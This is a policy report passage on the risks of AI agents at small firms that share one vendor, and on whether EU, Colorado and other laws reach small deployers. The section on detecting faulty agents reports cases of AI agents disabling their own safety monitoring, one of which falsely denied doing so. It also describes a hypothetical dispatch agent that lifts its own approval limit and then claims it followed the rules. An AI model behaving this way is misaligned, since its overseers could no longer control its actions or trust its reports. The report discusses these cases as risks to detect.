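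Even dealerships that used a different vendor were not fully protected. A group of 19 dealerships in New York and New Jersey used a competitor's main system but still couldn't deliver new cars, because they relied on a separate CDK service to connect to the state offices that register vehicles (Fortune, 2024). Similarly, a small carrier could buy dispatch agents from two vendors as a precaution and later find that both use the same AI model.

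### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A shared system can also do harm while it is working normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own judgment or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, instead of the separate mistakes they would make using their own judgment.

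For example, two carriers are each hiring a driver from three applicants, only one of whom is good. A carrier's own judgment puts the good driver first 50 percent of the time, and a shared tool does so 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, the good driver is equally likely to be second or last. The chances of hiring the good driver are:

| Method | First carrier | Second carrier | Either carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
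| Both use their own judgment | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Only the first uses the tool | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the tool | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each carrier improves its own chances by using the tool, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. If the tool ranks the good driver last, which happens 20 percent of the time, neither carrier hires that driver. When the carriers judge separately, the second may still hire the good driver if the first one doesn't.

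The paradox occurs in this example only if the tool ranks the good driver first between about 56 and 62.5 percent of the time. Below that range, a carrier does better using its own judgment if the other carrier already uses the tool. Above it, both carriers gain from sharing the tool.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm choosing after its competitor does better if the competitor used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking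 as its competitor.

The losses can also be small. With three applicants and under one set of assumptions, Kleinberg and Raghavan find that sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4 percent. In an example with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that overall welfare does not seem to be at grave risk.

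The argument applies to agents whose users compete for the same thing. If thousands of carriers use agents that rank loads identically, the carriers may all pursue one load and overlook another that is nearly as good. The argument doesn't apply to AI scribes, because one practice's accurate note doesn't make another's less accurate. For scribes, the danger of sharing a vendor comes from faults that affect every user.

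### Tests of shared errors

Most empirical tests measure whether systems make the same mistakes, not whether a whole market makes worse decisions. Shared mistakes matter most to the people the systems make decisions about. If three clinics use separate tools that each wrongly turn away 10 percent of patients, and the tools' errors are independent, all three clinics will turn away one patient in 1,000. If the clinics share a tool, all three will turn away one in ten.

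*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether AI systems that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail the same people, using prediction tasks from fairness research. Systems trained on the same data were more likely to do so. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose AI model, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. In 11 datasets, they found cases that every available system got wrong, and improvements to individual systems rarely made such cases less common.

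Buying language models from different companies may not protect a firm much against common errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 33 percent if each question had three equally tempting wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A small firm that uses a second vendor's agent to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

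These studies show that errors overlap, but none followed competing small businesses before and after they adopted the same agent. The claim that sharing a tool can leave all its users worse off still rests mainly on theory.

### RealPage and shared pricing

A shared tool can also benefit its users at their customers' expense. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software drew on private data from competing landlords, such as the rents in their current leases, which often differ from advertised rents. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, alleging that landlords were in effect coordinating their rents through the software. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the department also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where competitors shared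 sensitive information.

A landlord who rents out 100 apartments at $1,500 a month collects $150,000. If this landlord alone raises rents by 5 percent and loses 20 tenants to competitors, monthly revenue falls to $126,000. If all the landlords in the area raise rents by 5 percent and each loses two tenants, this landlord's revenue rises to $154,350. In a fragmented market, so many owners would normally struggle to agree on an increase and keep to it. Shared software could make that easier, even if the owners never speak to each other.

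Measures of concentration can fail to reflect this. Ten landlords with 10 percent of a market each have an HHI of 1,000, which is too low to count as moderately concentrated. If five of them set prices as one company would, the effective HHI is 3,000.

RealPage denied wrongdoing, arguing that landlords could reject its recommendations and that its use of combined, anonymous data had lowered rents and left fewer apartments empty. Part of this defense is plausible, because software that responds quickly to demand should also recommend rent cuts when demand is weak. But the freedom to reject recommendations matters less if most landlords usually accept them. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that coordinated pricing cost renters in buildings using such software an average of about $70 a month. That estimate depends on a model of what rents would otherwise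 have been.

The government and RealPage settled without a court resolving the argument, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). The deal included no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reports. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before.

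Renters did receive money in a separate class action against RealPage's customers. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports final approval of settlements with dozens of corporate landlords, who also denied the allegations. Most of the landlords were large companies, so the litigation offers little evidence of how a court would treat an owner with four apartments who simply followed the software's recommendations. But a dispatch agent that recommended freight rates based on other carriers' private contracts would raise the same issue.

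### Advantages of a shared vendor

A shared vendor can afford tests that none of its small customers could. If it has 50,000 customers, a $2 million testing program costs $40 per customer. The vendor can also detect errors that are too rare for a single customer to notice. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 tasks, a firm that gives it ten tasks a day will see one about every 27 years. The vendor would see about five a day across its 50,000 customers if it had access to their records and checked them.

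A shared vendor can also repair a fault for everyone at once. Witty testified that UnitedHealth and outside experts rebuilt Change's technology in weeks, which would normally take many months. Thousands of small practices running their own claims software could not have hired such a team, and many would probably have had weak security too. But UnitedHealth had owned Change for more than a year before the attack without closing the portal's security gap, so a vendor with the money to fix a weakness won't necessarily look for it.

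Updates that reach every customer at once can spread faults as quickly as repairs. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and Delta Air Lines lost $500 million in a week, according to Anderson and colleagues. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. A vendor could reduce this risk by sending each update to 1 percent of its customers first and waiting a few days. Those customers would be testing the update, so the vendor would need to tell them and give them a way to report problems.

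Splitting an industry among many small vendors would limit how far a bad update could spread, but the industry would not necessarily be safer, as the revoked ELDs showed.

### Detecting a faulty agent without technical staff

Outages are obvious, but an agent can also keep working while doing something its user didn't want. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

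OpenAI has engineers who can compare an agent's account of its work with a record of what it did, but the owner of a five-truck carrier may have only the agent's account. If the agent changes a setting so that it no longer asks for approval for bookings above $2,000, then reports that all bookings followed the rules, the owner might not find out until a bad contract arrives. The vendor might not notice either, because it doesn't know that this owner wanted a $2,000 limit.

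Koch and Wellbrock recommend that every agent have its own login, only the permissions it needs, a record of its actions and an off switch. They suggest starting with agents that can only read and draft, then moving to agents that prepare actions for a person to approve, and finally to agents that handle standard cases alone and pass on anything unusual. These limits help a small firm because they work even if nobody there can tell why an agent misbehaved. But Koch and Wellbrock also recommend a technical owner for each agent and regular monitoring of its quality, which a firm without technical staff would have to buy from someone else.

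The carrier's owner can do some checks without technical skill, as long as the information comes from outside the agent. The owner can compare bank deposits with invoices and ask brokers to send booking confirmations directly to a phone. These checks will often reveal an agent's mistake about money or a delivery, but they probably won't reveal a leak of customer data.

An outside integrator could look for the rest. If a fault affects one booking in 1,000, a carrier that books ten loads a day will see it about once every 100 days. An integrator that watches 40 such carriers will see it every two or three days and is more likely to recognize a pattern. Owners would need to know whether the vendor pays the integrator a commission, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about faults. The carriers would also share one more supplier, and a thief who stole the integrator's password might get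 into all 40 carriers' accounts.

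## Which deployers the law reaches

A legislature could require the owner of a five-truck carrier to supervise its dispatch agent and keep records of what the agent does. The effect would depend on whether the law covered firms that small and agents of that kind, and on whether anyone checked compliance. The European Union and Colorado have both passed laws that impose duties on deployers, and both rewrote those laws in 2026 before the main duties took effect.

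### The EU's duties for deployers

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, managing workers, judging credit applications and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, in which AI may affect safety.

Suppose a haulage company with 20 trucks uses an agent that assigns trips to drivers according to their past performance. That counts as managing workers, so the agent is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to follow the vendor's instructions and choose someone with the competence, training and authority to oversee the agent. The company must tell the drivers before it starts using the agent, and then monitor how the agent works. If the agent seems dangerous even when the company follows the instructions, the company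 must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report any serious incident immediately.

These duties apply regardless of the deployer's size, but they leave some flexibility. The owner of a small firm can be the overseer. A deployer must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs that the deployer controls. If the vendor of a subscription service holds all the logs, a small customer may have none to keep or to examine after an accident.

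Small firms may also struggle to prove that they comply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organizational chart is not evidence of oversight. An inspector would want to see who reviews the system, what makes that person step in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An owner who checks every trip may supervise the agent well without having any of this in writing.

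Many agents in fragmented industries are not high-risk, such as one that only negotiates freight rates with brokers and makes no decisions about workers. Driverless trucks and tractors come under separate vehicle laws, and the 2026 amendments treat other machinery, which could include field robots, similarly. Article 26 doesn't apply to these products, so the act's deployer duties largely exclude the machines that could injure people on a farm, though they still cover medical devices.

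### Relief for small firms and the new dates

The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028. The Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which had made compliance harder than expected.

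Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The haulage company could therefore adopt its agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as the design does not change significantly. Vendors update agents often, so the exemption could last for years or only weeks, depending on which updates count as significant.

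Most of the relief for small firms helps those that build AI. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and get priority access to an EU program for testing new systems under supervision. The amendments extend much of this relief to "small mid-caps". Steptoe, a law firm, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in annual turnover or at most €129 million in assets.

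Deployers benefit mainly from lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the deployer rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, and now for small mid-caps, the limit is whichever is lower. A haulage company with a turnover of €4 million could owe at most €120,000, and one with €150 million could owe at most €4.5 million.

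The EU also softened a duty that covers every deployer, including one that uses only a chatbot. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. According to the regulation, the stricter duty was a burden for smaller enterprises in particular. The new duty is easier for a small firm to meet, but it is hard to see how a firm could breach it except by doing nothing.

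Regulators will reach vendors more easily than deployers. The EU's AI Office will be the only supervisor for many systems whose vendor also built the underlying AI model. Its exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the vendor or belongs to the same company. National authorities will have to supervise all other deployers, including nearly all small firms.

### Colorado's vanished exemption

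Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. According to Workforce Bulletin, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to run a risk management program, assess their systems' impact or describe those systems on their websites.

The exemption applied only if the firm did not train the system on its own data and, HR Dive reports, made an impact assessment of the system available to consumers. In effect, a small firm could rely on its vendor's assessment as long as it used the product more or less as sold. It still had to notify people about the AI and let them appeal.

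The exemption never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's 2025 bill *SB25-318* would have broadened it but did not pass. The legislature then postponed the whole law from February to June 2026. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. In May, the legislature repealed the law and passed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

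The new law has no exemption for small deployers, which FPF (2026), a think tank on data policy, lists among the main changes. This matters less to small firms than it sounds, because the old exemption covered duties that the new law removes for all deployers. As the law firm Alston & Bird explains, deployers no longer have to run a risk management program or assess a system's impact.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers AI that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. For example, a ten-truck carrier in Denver that uses AI to rank applicants for driving jobs must display a notice about the AI. If it rejects someone, it must explain the AI's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent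 commercially reasonable." The carrier must keep records for three years.

The person who reconsiders the decision must have training and must look at the original evidence rather than simply accept the AI's answer. In a small office, this may be the same person who rejected the applicant. The phrase "commercially reasonable" may excuse a small firm from finding someone else, but it leaves the owner unsure what the law requires.

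The law covers firms of every size, but it excludes many of the agents discussed in this report. It exempts routine scheduling and tools that only draft or summarize information for a person to review, so it should not cover most AI scribes. Driverless tractors and agents that book freight also fall outside the law because they don't make decisions about consumers. The employment rules apply only to jobs that create an employer-employee relationship, so the Denver carrier could rank independent owner-operators without notifying them. Medical providers covered by the federal health privacy law get special accommodations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

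Only the attorney general can enforce the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. A firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This is fair to an owner who has never heard of the law, but it also often lets a careless firm wait for a complaint before doing anything.

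The start date for enforcement is uncertain. According to LawFuel, the pause also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement. LawFuel also says xAI won't file that request until the state finishes its detailed rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

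The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months' notice after the rules are final. Crenshaw also points out that the state has published no estimate of what compliance will cost. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the law would be a minor or serious expense for a ten-truck carrier.

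### Size limits in other states

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they leave out most small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. At $250,000 in revenue per truck, a carrier would need 112 trucks to reach the revenue threshold. Even then, the rules cover only decisions that the AI makes without meaningful human involvement.

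Other states' laws reach employers of different sizes. Illinois has restricted discriminatory AI in employment decisions since January 2026, under a civil rights law that covers employers with as few as one employee. Mills reports that Connecticut now requires employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. Federal law generally requires those notices only from employers with at least 100 employees, so the disclosure rule generally covers only employers of that size.

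| Rule | Businesses covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for deployers of high-risk AI | Any size | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Any size, with fewer duties below 50 employees | Never took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Any size | January 2027, enforcement paused |
| California's rules on automated decisions | About $28 million in revenue, or large amounts of personal data | January 2027 |
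| Illinois's rules on AI in employment | One or more employees | January 2026 |
| Connecticut's layoff disclosure | Generally 100 or more employees | October 2026 |

### What a 50-employee exemption would leave out

A nationwide US exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees would cover about 95 percent of firms with employees and 27 percent of their workers. The country also has roughly 30 million businesses with no employees, including many owner-drivers. With those included, the exemption would cover about 99 percent of businesses.

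The exemption would cover a smaller share of AI use, because small firms use less of it. If 19 percent of small firms and 37 percent of larger ones use AI, roughly as in the Census survey, about 91 percent of the firms that use AI would be exempt, but they would employ only about 16 percent of the workers at all firms that use AI.

In fragmented industries, the exemption would cover much more of the activity:

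| Industry | Businesses exempt | Activity exempt |
|---|---|---|
| All US employers | 95% | 27% of workers |
| Trucking | 92% to 99% of carriers | About 23% to 58% of trucks |
| Farming | At least 96% of farms | Roughly two-thirds of output or more |
| Medical practice | Most physician-owned practices | At most 42% of physicians |

These limits are rough because official data on these industries rarely sort businesses by number of employees. For trucking, the lower figures assume that nearly all carriers with ten or fewer trucks have fewer than 50 employees, and the higher figures assume the same of carriers with up to 100 trucks. The figures for trucks come from two different counts, and the lower one covers only fleets with fewer than five tractors. A carrier with five employees for every four trucks would reach 50 employees at 40 trucks.

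Fifty farm workers at $40,000 each would cost $2 million a year, which few farms with less than $5 million in income could afford. Family farms with incomes above $5 million and nonfamily farms together produce about a third of output. Even if all these farms had 50 employees, which is far from true, the farms that produce the other two-thirds would be exempt.

A medical practice with four other employees for each doctor has 50 employees when it has ten doctors. Practices that belong to hospital systems would count as part of a much larger employer, so the share of physicians in exempt practices can't be much higher than the 42.2 percent in private practice, and is probably lower.

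Employee counts can also be a poor measure of a firm's size. A carrier whose 200 trucks all belong to independent contractors might have 30 employees and be exempt. AI agents will make this problem worse if they let firms do more work with fewer people. A billing company that replaces 60 clerks with agents could drop below the threshold by adopting the technology the law is meant to regulate.

### How often anyone checks

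A law that covers every small firm still depends on inspectors. Dividing the number of businesses by the number of yearly checks gives the average time between visits:

| Type of check | Businesses or sites | Checks per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal and state investigations of motor carriers | 787,189 | About 10,000 to 15,000 | 52 to 79 years |
| Federal compliance reviews of health privacy | About 820,000 | About 850 | About 960 years |
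| Federal and state workplace safety inspections | About 8 million | About 70,000 | About 115 years |

Regulators look for carriers with bad records to investigate. If they chose at random, a carrier would have a 12 to 18 percent chance of an investigation over ten years. New carriers also get a separate safety audit, usually in their first year. Roadside inspections are much more common, at an average of nearly four a year per carrier, but they don't cover dispatch agents.

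The health privacy figure doesn't include complaints. The government receives about 30,000 of these a year and closes most without a full investigation. It opens a compliance review after any data breach that affects 500 or more people, so an organization with many patients is more likely to be reviewed. A farm that is exempt from workplace safety enforcement normally won't get a federal safety inspection.

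Regulators can target their visits only if they know who is doing badly. For carriers, they learn this from crashes and roadside inspections. Nothing similar exists for AI agents yet, so regulators can't tell from outside whether a carrier's agent is scheduling trips too tightly or its drivers are choosing to speed.

Complaints are a poor way to find violations, because people often don't know that AI affected them. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, with no exemption for small employers. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

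### One order for a whole fleet

California barred all of Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting November 11, 2026, by changing one permit. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the restriction because the cars kept entering construction zones. On November 5, three of them had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

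The order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. The other markets include Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards safely.

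The Waymo order worked quickly because one company controlled the software and needed the state's permission to use it. Waymo also operates the service, so the case doesn't show that such an order works only when there are few deployers. If 3,000 taxi owners each had one car with Waymo's system, California could still have restricted the permit, which it issues to the maker. A vendor of dispatch agents needs no such permission, and no regulator could stop hundreds of thousands of carriers from using a bad agent as quickly by visiting each one.

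The power to stop a company's operations also doesn't ensure that they are safe. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, a nationwide pause and corrective measures. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars then entered construction zones again. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A large deployer can also defend itself with data. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, although Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that the software changes so often that the record may not describe the cars now on the road. Ten driverless trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need 270 years to cover 270 million miles. Regulators would have to judge small fleets on the vendor's combined data, and individual owners could do little to show that they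 run their trucks more safely than others.

### Duties for vendors

Regulators can't visit most small deployers, so the companies those deployers depend on may matter more. Colorado's new law requires vendors to tell customers about an AI system's intended uses and known limits, how to monitor it and how to review its decisions. Vendors must also notify customers of important updates within a reasonable time. Small firms get this information without having to negotiate for it.

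Experience with logging devices and electronic health records shows that rules for vendors can reach small firms, but that these rules work only as well as the testing behind them.

The law's main gap is in its coverage of general-purpose AI. Colorado's vendor duties apply only if the vendor sells or configures a product for important decisions about people. If the Denver carrier asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants, the carrier probably still has to notify them, but the chatbot's vendor owes it no documentation. Small firms are especially likely to do this because they already pay for a chatbot.

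Colorado's law also voids contract terms that protect a company from the cost of its own discrimination, according to Alston & Bird. A vendor therefore can't use its standard contract to make a small customer pay for the vendor's violations. People harmed by discrimination can still sue under older laws, and courts then divide responsibility between vendor and deployer.

### Insurers as inspectors

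Insurers already visit, question and reject businesses that regulators never see. In the late 1980s, malpractice insurance in Massachusetts became cheaper for anesthesiologists who agreed to use new devices to monitor patients' oxygen and breathing. Serious anesthesia accidents became rarer over the following years, and premiums fell. The discount probably helped the devices spread, but hospitals and medical societies were also requiring them, so it's hard to say how much insurers contributed.

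An insurer could similarly give a discount to carriers whose agents can't book a trip that leaves no time for delays. It could check that setting electronically, and it would have a reason to, because it pays for many of those carriers' crashes. Insurers are therefore a more promising way to reach small carriers than regulators are, since these carriers must have liability coverage anyway.

But insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard policy forms used by many US insurers have included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion costs the insurer less than checking how thousands of small customers use their agents, but it leaves a small firm with no insurer to monitor its AI or help pay the people it harms. Outside trucking, businesses such as farms and offices often have no legal duty to buy liability coverage.

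### Requirements from large customers

Large customers can refuse to buy from firms that don't meet their standards. Many freight brokers and shippers require carriers to have $1 million in liability coverage, so many owner-drivers buy more than the federal minimum to get work. A broker could just as easily require a carrier to keep its AI agent's logs.

After contaminated spinach caused a deadly outbreak in 2006, California companies that sell leafy greens agreed to buy only from farms that meet a common safety standard. Government inspectors audit these companies, which sell about 99 percent of the state's leafy greens, a far larger share than most regulators cover. Romaine lettuce from California still caused outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, so it is less clear how much safer the audits made the food.

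Customers usually set rules about risks to themselves. A supermarket cares whether lettuce will make its shoppers ill, but it has less reason to care whether a driverless tractor could hit a farmworker. A shipper that finds carriers through a broker may not learn who is hauling its freight until the truck arrives. Hospitals can tell independent doctors which AI tools they may use inside the hospital, but not which to use in their own offices. Small suppliers may also have to pass a different audit for each large customer, which brings back the fixed costs that an exemption was supposed to remove.

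### Professional licenses

Licensing applies to people, so it doesn't depend on the size of the firm. A solo doctor needs the same license as a doctor in a large hospital. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. A doctor who signs a false AI-written note therefore can't expect to avoid discipline by blaming the software.

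Farmers who use the most dangerous pesticides also need certification or supervision by someone certified, and truck drivers can lose their commercial licenses for serious violations. A farmer who could lose certification has a reason to check an AI adviser's recommendations before spraying.

Evidence that licensing improves the quality of work is mixed, and licensing boards mostly act after something has gone wrong. Each year they discipline a few thousand of about a million doctors, usually for problems unrelated to technology. The larger gap is that agents often do work that never required a license, such as dispatching or medical reception. A driverless truck also has no driver whose license could be revoked.

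### Whether to exempt small deployers

The strongest reason to exempt small deployers is the fixed cost of duties such as writing a risk management program. Requiring 5,000 carriers to write separate assessments of the same agent would also create a lot of paperwork but little new information.

Duties that nobody checks are also unfair, because a conscientious owner would spend money on compliance while a competitor who ignored the law would almost certainly go unpunished. An exemption would at least treat them equally, and it would let regulators concentrate on deployers that affect more people.

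One argument against exempting small employers is that a faulty AI rejection harms an applicant just as much at a firm with 12 workers as at one with 12,000. If most employers in an industry are exempt, a driver may be unable to find one that the law covers. Small firms are also less likely to have written AI policies, so an exemption removes the legal duty where voluntary safeguards are weakest.

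Some firms also appear to stay small to keep an exemption. In France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with just under 50. A firm near such a threshold would have an extra reason to use an AI agent instead of hiring another employee.

Exempting small firms from some duties but not others avoids much of this conflict. The case for an exemption is persuasive for written programs and impact assessments, because a vendor can do most of this work once for all its customers. It is weak for telling people about the AI, keeping logs, reporting serious accidents and stopping a dangerous system, because these duties take little work unless something goes wrong. Accident reports from small firms would also give regulators information they now lack. Colorado's 2024 act came close to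 this division by letting small deployers rely on someone else's assessment while still requiring them to notify people.

For duties that need a threshold, the number of people affected is a better measure than the number of employees. California uses this kind of threshold, but sets it at 100,000 consumers, which is too high to cover most small firms. A threshold based on the number of decisions or miles driven would cover a five-person company whose agents screen 50,000 job applicants a year, but not a 60-person farm that uses AI once a season to hire two people.
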